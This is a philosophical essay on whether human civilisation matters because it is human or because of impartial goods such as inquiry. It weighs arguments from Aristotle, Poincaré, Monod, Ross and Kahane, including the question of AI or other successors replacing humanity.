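# Human-centred and impartial views of the worth of human civilisation and its successors

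## The question and the argument to be tested

People who think the survival of human civilisation matters give two broad kinds of reason. On human-centred views, it matters at least partly because it is human. On impartial views, it matters because it contains something good, such as happiness or understanding, that would be just as valuable elsewhere. In ordinary life the two kinds of view have much the same practical implications, since nobody knows of another civilisation. Their implications differ once something else might take humanity's place, and the philosophers and technologists in this dispute say artificial intelligence is the most likely successor.

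Suppose the choice is between humanity carrying on much as it is and humanity dying out without pain. In the second future, people have fewer and fewer children, the last generation lives in comfort and dies of old age, and a different civilisation takes over that knows more than humans ever did and lives better. Does the world lose anything in that future, and if so, what?

In the second future, nobody suffers and nobody forces anyone out. The newcomers keep the libraries and add to them. Their lives go well, which implies that they have experiences of their own. So anyone who thinks this future is worse cannot point to cruelty or lost knowledge. The loss, if there is one, must be the disappearance of humanity itself. Some philosophers deny that this would be much of a loss, and Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* even recommends a future of this kind.

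### Three senses of anthropocentrism

Anthropocentrism, or "human-centeredness" as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* puts it, is any view that puts humans at the centre of value. Humans can be at the centre in more than one way. Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, found the term so ambiguous that he advised environmental philosophers not to use it. The term is usable if we keep three ideas separate.

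One is the *human standpoint*, meaning that humans do all their valuing as humans. Hayward thinks this is inescapable because an ethic has to guide action. If someone declared a feature of the nonhuman world valuable, but it resembled nothing that any human already values, nobody would know what to do about it. Human features therefore remain the benchmark, even for people who want to extend moral concern far beyond humans.

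Another is *human priority*, the idea that humans count for more than others simply because they are human. The last is *human uniqueness*, the idea that only humans have the feature that makes a being or a civilisation count, such as reason, language or the pursuit of knowledge.

A person can hold any one of these without the other two. Hayward gives an example for the human standpoint. Someone who judges by human benchmarks may find that consistency requires her to put an animal's vital interest above a human's trivial one. She knows pain and hunger from her own experience, sees that a whale can feel both, and concludes that its life outweighs somebody's wish for a cheaper lubricant. She neither gives humans priority nor thinks that only humans count.

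*The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, gives an example of human priority alone. It describes Martin Luther's view that human beings are hideously fallen and can do nothing about it by their own efforts, yet their condition is a central concern of God's. On this view, humans matter enormously, but not because of any excellence of their own, and God, rather than humans, judges that they matter.

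An astronomer might hold only the belief in human uniqueness. She thinks that only understanding makes a civilisation important, that this is true on any planet and for any judge, and that long searching has found no one else who understands anything. She therefore ranks humanity first, but if a signal arrived from equally thoughtful aliens, she would rank them equally with humanity. Hayward would reply that she and Luther are both judging as humans, whether they admit it or not. He may well be right, but a person can fail to believe something that is true of her, so the astronomer can believe that humans are unique without believing that she judges as a human.

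The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* divides anthropocentrism differently, by how much humans count. In the strong form, only humans have intrinsic value. In the weak form, humans have so much more of it than anything else that favouring them is nearly always justified. This division doesn't specify why humans count, which is what matters when a successor appears, since it might have humanity's best features without being human.

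Two terms of criticism go with these ideas. *Speciesism* is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Critics consider this a prejudice and use the word against views that give humans priority. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, traces the term to the psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined it in 1970 by analogy with racism, and to the philosopher Peter Singer, who made it famous. Hayward adds a subtler charge, *human chauvinism*. The human chauvinist agrees that species membership alone proves nothing and names a feature instead, such as language. If evidence then shows that another creature has the feature, he refines the definition until only humans qualify again. Hayward allows that claims of human uniqueness can be honest, but the chauvinist would keep making his whatever the evidence.

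### Value and its bearers

A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Most people think happiness has final value and money does not. Philosophers long equated final value with intrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates the two and cites several philosophers who hold that some things have final value because of their relations to other things. A letter from a dead friend is a plausible example. One may treasure it for its own sake because of who wrote it, so a perfect copy could not replace it. The distinction matters here because, if a civilisation can have final value partly through its history, a successor might match it in every internal respect and still lack some of that value.

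*Impartial value* gives everyone the same reason to promote or respect it, whoever has it and whoever is judging. Final value need not be impartial, since a friendship may be good for its own sake and still give the two friends reasons that no stranger has. The *bearer* of a value is the particular individual, species or civilisation that has the valuable feature. When a dog is happy, happiness is the value and the dog is its bearer. Someone who cares only about the feature will accept replacing one bearer with another that has more of it, but someone who cares about the bearer may refuse.

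*Partiality* means giving extra weight to those with whom one has a special relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, most people are very partial towards relatives, friends and others with whom they are affiliated. One point in dispute is whether belonging to the same species is the right kind of relation for partiality.

*Inquiry*, finally, is the activity of seeking knowledge and understanding, as distinct from the knowledge it produces. A sealed archive preserves knowledge, but no inquiry takes place in it. A researcher who spends thirty years on a false hypothesis has inquired, even if they have little knowledge to show for it. A successor that knew everything would hold more knowledge than humanity ever did, but inquiry would have stopped because there was nothing left to ask.

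The classic image of impartiality comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He begins with a single life. To work out what is good for a person on the whole, one compares and adds up the goods of different moments, and a moment matters no less merely because it comes later. In *Methods of Ethics*, he then does the same across lives, forming the notion of universal good by adding up the goods of all individual "human---or sentient---existences". No individual's good is more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds to expect more good in one life than in another. He adds a second principle, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not merely at some part of it. From these two principles he derives a duty to regard anyone else's good as much as one's own, except where it is smaller or harder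 to know or to bring about.

Sidgwick's parenthesis "if I may say so" shows that he knew he was using a figure of speech. Williams doubts that any such viewpoint exists, and his doubt has large consequences for the dispute. Singer, however, quoted the phrase in his case against speciesism, as Hopster recounts. The phrase suits that case because Sidgwick (1907) agreed with Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that a utilitarian should count the happiness of every being capable of pleasure and pain, and he thought it arbitrary to leave any of them out.

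Sidgwick still left room for ordinary attachments. He thought that even someone aiming at universal good should mostly look after a limited number of people close to him. A species might look after its own for the same reason. But such partiality is justified only as a means to the greatest total good, so it is no longer justified when something else would produce more. In the opening choice, the second future contains more good by stipulation, so a follower of Sidgwick has to prefer it unless the presence of humans is itself a further good that the description left out.

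### Kinds of successor and kinds of extinction

A *successor* is a later kind of being that takes over humanity's place and possibly its projects. At least four kinds appear in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they are connected to the people who came before them.

Altered human descendants would be the product of many generations of genetic or bodily change. The change could be so gradual that there was no last human among their ancestors, even though a biologist would classify the descendants differently. Uploaded minds would be made by copying. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes forecasts in which researchers map a brain synapse by synapse and reproduce the individual mind in some combination of hardware and software. It is hard to say whether the person would survive this process or only leave a duplicate. A wholly uploaded civilisation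 might still be humanity in a new medium if people survive uploading, but if they don't, everyone will have died and only close copies of them will remain.

Artificial minds would be built rather than copied from a person. Danaher, a philosopher who welcomes the prospect, calls them "artificial offspring" and expects them to mix human-like and non-human-like qualities. They could inherit human culture by learning it, much as a pupil does. Aliens would have the weakest connection to humanity, since they would inherit nothing from it and might never learn that it had existed.

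From Sidgwick's point of view, none of this matters in itself. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) apply similar thinking to individuals in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, arguing that a possible artificial being that differed from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration. This conditional claim does not settle which respects are relevant. Most people, though, would probably prefer to be succeeded by their own altered descendants rather than by aliens who knew and enjoyed just as much. Anyone with that preference gives weight to their connection to the successor as well as to what the successor is like.

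"Extinction" needs the same care, because it can mean the end of *Homo sapiens* or the end of humanity together with all its heirs. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a polemic against the enthusiasts for replacement, complains that transhumanists (who want to remake the human body and mind by technology) and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the very long-run future) conflate the two by counting as "humanity" any posthuman descendants with capacities such as consciousness. On that definition, the species could vanish without "human extinction" having occurred, and a person could campaign against extinction without caring whether there were any humans. The article calls this sneaky. It may only be a choice of definition, and a defensible one for somebody who thinks that the valuable things would live on in the heirs. But the complaint has force, because most people who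 hear "human extinction" think of the species.

The human species could also outlive its civilisation. The New Atlantis essay mentions a future in which some humans survive in zoo-like settings or on reservations, under the care of machines. Human civilisation, as a society that runs its own affairs and pursues its own questions, would arguably be over. If unrelated aliens settled an empty Earth, inquiry would continue there after humanity and all its heirs were gone.

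### The argument in four steps

The case for putting human civilisation first because it inquires can now be set out:

1. Inquiry is the highest final value.
2. Human civilisation is the only known bearer of inquiry.
3. So human civilisation has the highest worth.
4. So its survival comes first.

Step 1 is a claim about value that doesn't mention humans. The mathematician Henri Poincaré and the biologist Jacques Monod both expressed similar views, but impartiality does not require it. Sidgwick thought that the objective relations of a conscious subject, considered apart from the accompanying consciousness, were not ultimately good, so he rejected knowledge as a rival to happiness as an ultimate good.

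Step 2 is a factual claim, and the evidence on Earth supports it fairly well. Williams lists what sets humans apart: highly articulated languages, literatures, and technologies that accumulate over history. He grants that there is dispute about how far other primates pass on learned skills, but still finds a "sharp and spectacular behavioural gap" between humans and their nearest relatives. Beyond Earth, the claim depends entirely on the word "known". Nobody has found other inquirers, but this does not show that there are none.

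That word is missing from step 3. The premises support only the conclusion that human civilisation has the highest worth of anything anyone knows about. Its *cosmic significance*, meaning how much it matters compared with everything else of value in the universe, depends on what else the universe contains. The inference also requires the assumption that a civilisation's worth comes from the value it bears. That is reasonable, but this kind of worth can depend on scarcity. For example, a museum with the only surviving copy of a manuscript is no longer indispensable to scholars if a second copy is found elsewhere.

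The phrase "comes first" in step 4 makes a much stronger claim than intrinsic value is usually thought to support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly agree that intrinsic value creates a *prima facie* duty to protect the thing that has it, a duty that other considerations can outweigh. A defender could reply that all further inquiry requires survival, so whoever puts inquiry highest must put survival first. But this reply leaves open what has to survive. If "human civilisation" includes its artificial heirs, step 4 gives no protection to human beings once those heirs are functioning. If it means a civilisation of *Homo sapiens*, step 4 holds only as long as nobody else can carry out the inquiry.

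Critics object that the preference for humans is arbitrary, because being human is no better a reason for favouring someone than being white or male. They also object that a successor could take over the role that step 2 gives to humanity and carry the value forward without humans.

Answering either objection makes the other harder for the defender to answer. She can meet the charge of arbitrariness by resting humanity's worth entirely on inquiry, which she would honour in any being, as the astronomer does. But then she has no grounds to object if a better inquirer takes humanity's place. To object, she has to say that something about humanity in particular also matters, and the critic will ask what it is and why valuing it isn't simply prejudice.

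## The case for knowledge as the highest value

The argument for putting human civilisation first begins with the claim that inquiry is the highest final value. Many people think knowledge is good for its own sake. Even Sidgwick, who disagreed, admitted that cultivated people tend to treat knowledge and art as ends apart from the pleasure they give. But the claim that nothing else is as good as knowledge is much stronger. Aristotle, Poincaré, Monod and W. D. Ross all put knowledge, or the search for it, at or near the top, for very different reasons.

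### An activity wanted for nothing else

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that complete human happiness consists in contemplation, which means roughly dwelling on truths one has already grasped. He takes happiness to be an activity rather than a feeling, and reasons that the happiest life will exercise the best thing in us, which he thinks is the understanding.

He then lists other advantages of contemplation. People can contemplate more continuously than they can do anything else, and the pleasures of philosophy are pure and stable. A wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with fellow-workers, whereas a just person needs other people to treat justly. Only contemplation seems to be loved for itself, because nothing comes of it beyond the contemplating. Soldiers fight to bring about peace, and politicians seek power, reputation or the happiness of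 their fellow citizens, so even their noblest activities aim at something further.

These advantages are weaker evidence than they seem, because sunbathing shares them. It can go on for hours, requires nobody else and is enjoyed for its own sake, yet few would call it the highest good. Aristotle would answer, fairly, that sunbathing doesn't exercise the best thing in us. But then his argument depends on his high opinion of the understanding, and continuity and self-sufficiency add little to it. He supports that opinion by calling the understanding the most divine element in us and its objects the best things anyone can know. A reader who doesn't already rank thinking above loving people or making things has little reason to agree.

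It is also doubtful that an activity is better for having no further result. A surgeon who loves operating finds the work worthwhile in itself and also saves lives, and it would be odd to think the work would be nobler if the patients gained nothing. The fact that people love contemplation for itself shows at most that it has final value, which many other things also have.

Aristotle's subject is the best life for a person. Someone can agree that no life is better than one of contemplation and still think that she should leave her books to help a neighbour in pain. In the following chapter, Aristotle calls the life of practical virtue happy in a secondary way and accepts that a philosopher who lives among other people will choose to act well towards them. He gives no rule for how much contemplation to give up when it conflicts with acting well, but a ranking of values has to settle such conflicts.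 He also thinks that people contemplate through something divine in them rather than as humans, which makes his view hard to use in support of a human-centred one.

### What is left when suffering is gone

Poincaré (1907), in *The Value of Science*, calls the search for truth the only end worthy of our activities. He accepts that we should relieve suffering first, but argues that not to suffer is only a "negative ideal", which annihilating the world would achieve more surely. In his view, we free people from material cares so that they can use their freedom to study and contemplate truth.

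The first half of this argument is strong. If only the absence of suffering mattered, no world could be better than an empty one. Hardly anyone believes that, so there must be things worth having as well as things worth avoiding. But the argument supports friendship, music and ordinary enjoyment as much as it supports truth, because annihilating the world would end them too.

Poincaré concedes that science cannot make people happy and that animals may suffer less than humans do. But he thinks that people who have tasted knowledge always come back to it, as someone who has gone blind longs for the light, and that they would now be much less happy without science. This psychological claim is probably true of mathematicians. However, he is defending knowledge partly for its effect on happiness, so the claim can hardly show that happiness is not an end.

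Poincaré's explanation of why we relieve suffering, that it frees people for contemplation, is less convincing. It implies that we have no reason to give morphine to a patient with a week to live, who is unlikely to spend a painless week studying anything, and he surely didn't believe that. More charitably, he may have meant that suffering is more urgent, but that truth makes life worth living once we have dealt with suffering. On that reading, he ranks truth above other good things but not above the relief of pain.

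Poincaré uses "truth" to mean moral as well as scientific truth, and he regards justice as one aspect of moral truth. He thinks both kinds demand complete sincerity and freedom from prejudice, and that whoever loves one will love the other. This broad definition makes it easier to accept his thesis that truth is the sole worthy end, since working out what justice requires counts as pursuing truth. But a person who finds the moral truth may discover that she ought to stop studying and help someone. Poincaré also says that we learn from ethics which goals to aim at, and from science only how to reach them. His thesis is about goals, so by his own account no scientific success could support it.

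### What scientists have to accept

The French molecular biologist Jacques Monod tried to derive an ethic from that separation of facts from goals. Monod (1970) argues in *Chance and Necessity* that science began when people adopted what he calls the postulate of objectivity, which forbids mixing value judgments with claims to knowledge. The decision to adopt the postulate could not itself have been objective knowledge, because by the postulate's own standard none existed beforehand. It must therefore have been an ethical decision, one that treated objective knowledge as valuable. So anyone who accepts science has accepted the first principle of an "ethic of knowledge". Monod's full version of this ethic makes knowledge the supreme value and the measure of all others.

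He thinks no other ethic suits a modern society. In his view, religions, theories of natural rights and Marxism all try to derive values from nature or history. Modern societies owe their wealth to science, yet they still teach these systems, which science has undermined.

Even if Monod is right that science rests on a value judgment, scientists only have to accept a rule about how to inquire. (He may not be right, since a drug company might insist on objectivity only because careless trials lead to drugs that don't work.) A toxicologist who hopes that a compound is safe must not let the hope affect her measurements, but she doesn't break the rule by going home early to look after her sick father or by refusing to run a test that would injure someone. The rule doesn't determine how much inquiry there should be or what people should give up for it. Similarly, a judge has to ignore her friendships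 while she hears a case, but that doesn't mean legal impartiality matters more than friendship. Monod would need a further argument to show that the value scientists must respect while they are inquiring is also the highest value.

Monod's claim about modern societies doesn't supply it. He considers speech and action "authentic" only if they keep values and knowledge explicitly distinct. Someone could admit that she cannot prove happiness matters most, and that nothing in nature shows that it does, yet choose to live as though it did. She would meet Monod's requirement, so her ethic would be as compatible with science as his.

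Monod's best reply is that he never meant to derive the supremacy of knowledge from anything. He says that the ethic of knowledge differs from older systems because people impose it on themselves, and he bases moral responsibility on the freedom of that choice. This answers the charge of faulty inference, but it also means that other people can choose differently without making a mistake. The woman who chose happiness is as entitled to her supreme value as Monod is to his. On this account the supremacy of knowledge isn't impartial, since it binds only those who have chosen it.

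The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar criticism in The New York Review of Books in 1971, concluding that Monod had inadvertently talked himself into existentialism. Toulmin also asked why our values should form a single system at all. When asked much the same question at a meeting in London, Monod had answered that mankind cannot survive without a systematic code of values backed by some sort of myth. This may be true, but it is an odd defence, because it makes human survival the reason for honouring knowledge above everything. Toulmin thought a real Darwinian would regard a people's values as a population, in which each value can change more or less independently as circumstances change. If he is right, knowledge can be extremely important even if there is no highest value.

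The last chapter of Monod's book sounds like a sermon, as Roberts complains in *The Anthropomorphic Illusion* (1972), a Christian reply to it. But a writer who thinks that nobody can prove an ethic can do little except show why his own is attractive. Monod suggests that people need an ideal above themselves, one that could even justify self-sacrifice, and that knowledge might meet this need because it is something for people to serve rather than use. He admits he doesn't know whether such an austere ethic could satisfy anyone.

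### Two meanings of "highest"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. He did not rely on a proof or a choice. His exact ranking matters here because he did not simply put knowledge first.

*Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (Skelton, 2024) reconstructs Ross's ranking of the things that are good in themselves. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross names four: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice in the sense of happiness in proportion to merit. He thinks virtue is "infinitely" better than pleasure, justice or bare knowledge, and he ranks knowledge above pleasure. But he counts knowledge gained out of a desire to know as having the nature of virtue, so this kind of knowledge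 seems to share the top place.

Ross revised his ranking in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), where he put intellectual and artistic activity beside virtue. In the chapter *The Nature of Goodness*, he argues that all of these are admirable, whereas nobody is admirable merely for feeling pleasure. He holds that an innocent pleasure is good only in the sense that it is right for other people to take satisfaction in it. When moral and intellectual activity compete, he leaves the decision to our fallible judgment of the particular case. He does not rank knowledge alone above everything else in either book.

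"Infinitely better" is an example of *lexical priority*, a term that comes from the way dictionaries order words. Any word beginning with A comes before any word beginning with B, and the second letter matters only if the first is the same. If knowledge has lexical priority over welfare, an outcome with more knowledge is always better, and welfare matters only when two outcomes contain equal knowledge. The American political philosopher John Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way, so a society must never violate basic rights to distribute benefits more fairly.

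"Highest" can also mean that knowledge has a heavy *weight*. If *k* is the amount of knowledge in an outcome and *w* is the amount of welfare, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *ak* + *w*,

where *a* is a large number. Knowledge then counts for a great deal, but for any particular gain in knowledge, some loss of welfare would be too high a price.

Suppose a government can fund either a policy that yields one new theorem or relief for 1,000 people who would otherwise spend twenty years in chronic pain. Without the funding, nobody would ever prove the theorem. Nobody will find a use for it, and none of the patients would discover anything if they were well.

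Under lexical priority, the government should choose the theorem even if there are a million patients and only six specialists are interested in the result. The patients' pain could affect the decision only if both policies produced exactly the same amount of knowledge, which would almost never happen.

Under heavy weighting, somebody has to decide how much pain a theorem is worth. Without treatment, the patients would suffer for 20,000 person-years in total. If a theorem is worth as much as sparing 5,000 person-years of pain, the government should treat the patients. If it is worth 50,000, the government should choose the theorem. But if there were 3,000 patients, they would suffer for 60,000 person-years, and the government should treat them instead. These numbers are invented, and perhaps nobody could give good ones, but anyone who accepts a finite number also accepts that enough pain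 would outweigh the theorem.

The lexical verdict seems monstrous, so it needs a powerful argument. Ross's arguments mostly compare virtue with pleasure. In one, he argues that if the two were commensurable, a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would be good on the whole, which he finds incredible. Skelton replies that each further unit of pleasure might add less value than the one before, until it adds none. It would then be hard for pleasure to make up for serious cruelty, and we could explain Ross's conviction without treating virtue as infinitely better than pleasure.

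Ross himself came to think his 1930 view was unstable. He had placed virtue and pleasure on a single scale, ranking even the least virtue above any amount of pleasure. In *The Nature of Goodness*, he concedes that if they shared a scale, enough pleasure for enough people would counterbalance a little virtue. He could not believe this, so he concluded that pleasure must be good in a different sense from virtue. The philosopher David Phillips, whom Skelton quotes, asks why a difference in sense should settle what we ought to produce. Even if virtue and pleasure are good in different senses, a government must still decide how to divide one budget between them.

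Even if Ross is right about pleasure, pain may be different. Skelton points out that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought pain a far greater evil than pleasure is a good. Someone who agrees with Moore can hold that no amount of pleasure is worth as much as understanding and still treat the patients before paying for the theorem. Poincaré may have held a view of this kind, in which knowledge is the best thing to have but doesn't take precedence over preventing the worst things that can happen to people.

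Ross's view of the theorem would depend partly on how the patients come to be in pain. He thinks the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to do good, so he would have strong reason to oppose a policy that caused the pain. But this policy only fails to relieve it. Both options therefore fall under the duty to do good, and within that duty Ross gives virtue and intellectual activity priority over other people's pleasure and, Skelton assumes, over the prevention of their pain. Skelton objects that this rigid order spoils the most attractive feature of Ross's ethics, which is that any duty can give way to another when enough is at stake. He thinks Ross should let goods outweigh one another in the same way, and this seems right.

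The case for putting human civilisation first depends on which of the two meanings is used. If knowledge has lexical priority and inquiry depends on human civilisation, then civilisation's survival comes before everything else, because no amount of welfare could outweigh future inquiry. It is far more believable that knowledge is only heavily weighted, in which case the survival of inquiry matters a great deal, but enough suffering could still outweigh it.

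### Possessing truth and seeking it

Knowledge and inquiry usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one people value. Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, an eighteenth-century German dramatist and critic, imagined having to choose between them. In the English version on QuoteWise, God holds all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the steady drive for truth, on the condition that Lessing will always err. Lessing chooses the left hand. He thinks that possessing truth makes people passive, lazy and proud, whereas pursuing it extends their powers.

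Aristotle would presumably choose the right hand, since he expects people who have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than those still seeking it. The two men may disagree about value less than this suggests, because Lessing's reasons mostly concern how having the truth affects a person. If God promised that the truth would leave Lessing as energetic and modest as before, those reasons would no longer apply. To defend his choice, he would then have to say that seeking truth is better in itself than having it.

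It is also unclear what Lessing gets if he must err for ever. He might keep getting closer to the truth without ever reaching it, as Poincaré fears scientists do. That would be an attractive life, but it would include a good deal of knowledge, because a scientist whose theory is slightly wrong still knows much more than one whose theory is hopeless. Or he might never get anything right, in which case the left hand contains inquiry without knowledge, and the choice looks much less attractive. If physicians spent a thousand years investigating a plague with great care and were wrong every time, we might admire them, but we would want them to accept the answer as a gift if the plague were still killing people.

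Perhaps what people value most in science is discovery, which neither hand contains. Someone who takes the right hand receives the truth without having worked for it, while someone who takes the left works without finding anything. Moore believed that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and a discovery may be worth more than the effort and the resulting knowledge would be separately. If so, the choice between the two hands cannot show whether inquiry or knowledge matters more, because it removes the combination that gave both much of their value.

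Those who rank knowledge or inquiry at or near the top disagree about whether seeking knowledge matters more than having it. Lessing prefers the seeking, and Ross in 1939 counts the activity that leads to knowledge among the admirable things. Poincaré praises the search, though he also speaks of contemplating truth. But Aristotle prefers the state of having knowledge, and Monod wants people to serve true knowledge itself. A defender of inquiry therefore cannot cite them all as support. If Aristotle is right, a civilisation that had learned everything worth knowing could stop inquiring and lose nothing important.

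### Trivial facts, cruel experiments and lives with little study

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls uses the example to ask what makes a life good for the person living it, but it is also a problem for anyone who ranks knowledge highest. Each time the man counts a new lawn, he learns a truth nobody knew before. If every gain in knowledge outweighs every gain in welfare, it is better that he finish counting a lawn than help the thousand patients.

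Poincaré had faced the same objection from the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who asked whether we have nothing better to do than count ladybirds. He replied that scientists look for facts that can be used many times, rather than collecting them at random, because a general law condenses a great deal of experience into a small space. This is possible only because nature repeats itself. If there were 60 billion chemical elements instead of 60 or so, each as common as the others, every pebble would probably consist of something unknown, and what we had learned from other pebbles would be useless. The number of ladybirds varies erratically, so counting them teaches us little about anything else. Once scientists have established a rule, they look for exceptions, and above all for hidden similarities between things that seem different.

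This is a good reply, because understanding is what matters, and a million unconnected facts may contain very little of it. The reply also explains why counting insects is sometimes worthwhile, as when an ecologist wants to find out why they are disappearing. But it makes lexical priority much less appealing. Only *important* knowledge could take precedence over welfare, and importance comes in degrees. The defender would have to find a point at which a discovery becomes just important enough to outweigh any amount of agony, while a slightly less important one would not outweigh a headache. Weighting avoids this problem, since a trivial fact can have a tiny weight.

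Poincaré adds that scientists study nature because it is beautiful, and that it would not be worth knowing otherwise. The beauty he means is the harmonious order of nature's parts, which the intellect can grasp. If he is right, the value of knowledge depends on the beauty of what is known, and it is less clear that knowledge is the highest value.

Cruel research is a more serious problem for this view. Suppose doctors could learn the course of a disease only by infecting prisoners against their will. Someone who thinks that knowledge is the highest value seems to have a reason to approve. Poincaré's remark that science can never be immoral doesn't help, because although it may be true of what the doctors find out, an experiment is something they do to people. Monod sees this more clearly when he says that every action serves or harms some value.

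Ross gives the better reply. He distinguishes how good a result would be from what we may do to bring it about. Since the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to do good, the doctors may not infect the prisoners merely because the findings would be valuable. But Ross also thinks that a harmful act can be right if it produces a sufficiently large surplus of good. If intellectual activity were infinitely better than freedom from pain, any real gain in understanding might count as such a surplus, and the duty not to harm would then give the prisoners very little protection. So this reply, too, works properly only for someone who gives knowledge a finite weight.

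Many people spend their lives raising children, nursing the sick or working on farms, with little study. Some have disabilities that make study impossible, and some die in infancy. If knowledge is the highest value, their lives may seem to matter less than the lives of scholars. Aristotle allows that a life of moral virtue is happy in a secondary way, but this still ranks it below a life of study. Ross has a better answer, because he holds that nothing outranks virtue, and a kind person who never opens a book has virtue. But this answer works only for someone who lets virtue share the top place with knowledge, and it does not apply to infants.

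Ross does not give pleasure a secure place in a good life. He ranks knowledge and virtue above it, and he answers the charge that this would make the best life ascetic in two ways. He says that knowledge and virtue are among the surest sources of happiness, and that people pursue them more efficiently if they sometimes enjoy themselves. Skelton replies that enjoyment seems worth having even when it doesn't make anyone more efficient. It would be perverse to let children play only because play will make them better scholars.

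The most promising reply separates the value of what people do from how much the people count. Understanding a galaxy may be worth more than understanding a bus timetable, but it doesn't follow that an astronomer's pain matters more than a bus driver's. A defender of inquiry should say this, but her own argument measures the worth of human civilisation by the inquiry it contains, and she now refuses to measure the worth of human beings in that way. She can say that individuals count for their own sake, while a civilisation has worth only through what goes on in it. But then people have claims that don't depend on their civilisation's inquiry, and she has accepted a second source of value that may compete with inquiry.

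## Why human inquiry rather than inquiry as such

Even if inquiry is the highest final value, it doesn't follow that human civilisation is worth more than anything else. Water matters more to a desert village than almost anything, but the villagers needn't prize one particular spring above everything, because another might serve them equally well. Someone who praises human civilisation for inquiring could value inquiry wherever it occurs, or human inquiry in particular.

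On the *carrier reading*, human civilisation matters because inquiry goes on in it. Any civilisation that inquired equally well would matter equally, and if one appeared just as humanity disappeared, the world would be no worse. On the *distinct-good reading*, human inquiry is a good of its own kind, because human curiosity, history and need are part of it. People study a plague because they fear dying of it, and look for a river's source because their grandparents told stories about it. A being without those fears and stories might reach the same conclusions, but its inquiry would lack something ours has.

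Imagine that humanity and a distant alien civilisation inquire equally well and know nothing of each other. Humanity dies out painlessly, and by coincidence the aliens double their efforts. The world has lost nothing on the carrier reading, but it has lost something on the distinct-good reading, much as it would if Portuguese died out while the number of Japanese speakers doubled, even if there were as much conversation as before.

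Many people will feel that the second reading is closer to the truth, and they may be right. But it doesn't support putting human civilisation first, because human inquiry could be distinct without being the best. The aliens' inquiry would also be distinct, as is that of any particular country or family. The arguments of Aristotle, Poincaré and Monod concern truth or knowledge in general, so a defender who wants to rank *human* inquiry highest needs a new argument.

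She should also say which part of human inquiry makes it distinct. Other beings could also have curiosity and needs. A Martian who fell ill would have a reason to study medicine, and might study it as anxiously as we do. Only the history is strictly unrepeatable, because nobody else can be the people who first worked out that the sun is a star after thousands of years of thinking otherwise. But a successor that learned from humans could continue that history, as each human generation does, so the history alone doesn't show that the next inquirers have to be human.

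### Creator and repository

Monod's ethic of knowledge shows how easily a writer can slip from one reading to the other. He calls man the "creator and repository" of true knowledge. "Repository" suggests the carrier reading, since people can move the contents of one storehouse to another. "Creator" fits either reading. A baker creates loaves that another baker could have made, whereas only Schubert could have written Schubert's songs. Scientific discoveries seem more like the loaves, since somebody else would probably have discovered penicillin if its discoverers had not.

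However, Monod also describes man as "precious in his very strangeness". He thinks that belonging to both the animal kingdom and the kingdom of ideas torments and enriches humans, and that they express this double nature in art, poetry and love. An artificial mind wouldn't be an animal, so it couldn't be precious in this way. Monod adds that humans have an inborn need for explanation, probably inherited from ancestors whose myths held their tribes together. This sounds like the distinct-good reading, in which need and history are part of the activity.

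But by Monod's account, the need for explanation produced religions and philosophical systems as well as science, and science doesn't satisfy it. People wanted a story that gave them a necessary place in nature, but according to science they emerged by chance. The need may explain why humans began to inquire, but it doesn't make them better at it. A successor that had never wanted a myth might find it easier to keep its wishes out of its results, as Monod's ethic requires. So the passage about strangeness gives a reason to cherish human beings other than their service to knowledge. Monod seems to value both human beings and knowledge, and to assume that the two will always go together.

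### Being alone in the universe

A defender who accepts the carrier reading can still say that humans matter enormously if there are no other carriers. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), by the philosopher Guy Kahane, gives the most careful version of this argument.

Kahane begins by separating value from significance. Something is significant only if it has or brings about enough value to merit attention, and how much attention it merits depends on what else is in view. A stain on your suit may deserve some thought on an ordinary morning but none when you have just witnessed a terrible accident, even though the stain is just as bad as before. When we judge cosmic significance, everything is in view. Bernard Williams denies that anyone could occupy such a viewpoint, but Kahane thinks it requires only the ability to compare the values of different things, which people do all the time.

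He argues that we have value and that, if there is no life elsewhere, nothing else in the universe has any, since it makes no difference in itself whether a lifeless planet explodes. So if we are alone, we have all the value there is, and our cosmic significance is immense. The size of the universe is irrelevant because nearly all of it is empty.

Kahane acknowledges that the "we" in this argument could include other animals. If pain and pleasure matter, then cows matter, so the argument so far shows only that sentient life on Earth is cosmically significant. To reach a conclusion about humans, he adds the premise that intelligence brings a superior kind of value. He expects nearly everyone to accept this, though for different reasons. Some would point to thought, others to love or moral agency, and others would say only that intelligent beings can be much happier or unhappier. None of these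 reasons requires inquiry to be the highest value, so someone who rejected everything Monod says about knowledge could still accept Kahane's argument in full.

Other civilisations would reduce our share of the universe's total value, but not the amount of value in our own civilisation. Suppose human civilisation contains 100 units of value. If the universe is otherwise empty, the total is also 100 units. If there are a million equally good civilisations, including ours, the total is 100 million units and our share is one millionth, but our civilisation still contains 100 units. Similarly, when a child recovers from meningitis, her recovery is just as good for her whether or not other children are recovering in another galaxy.

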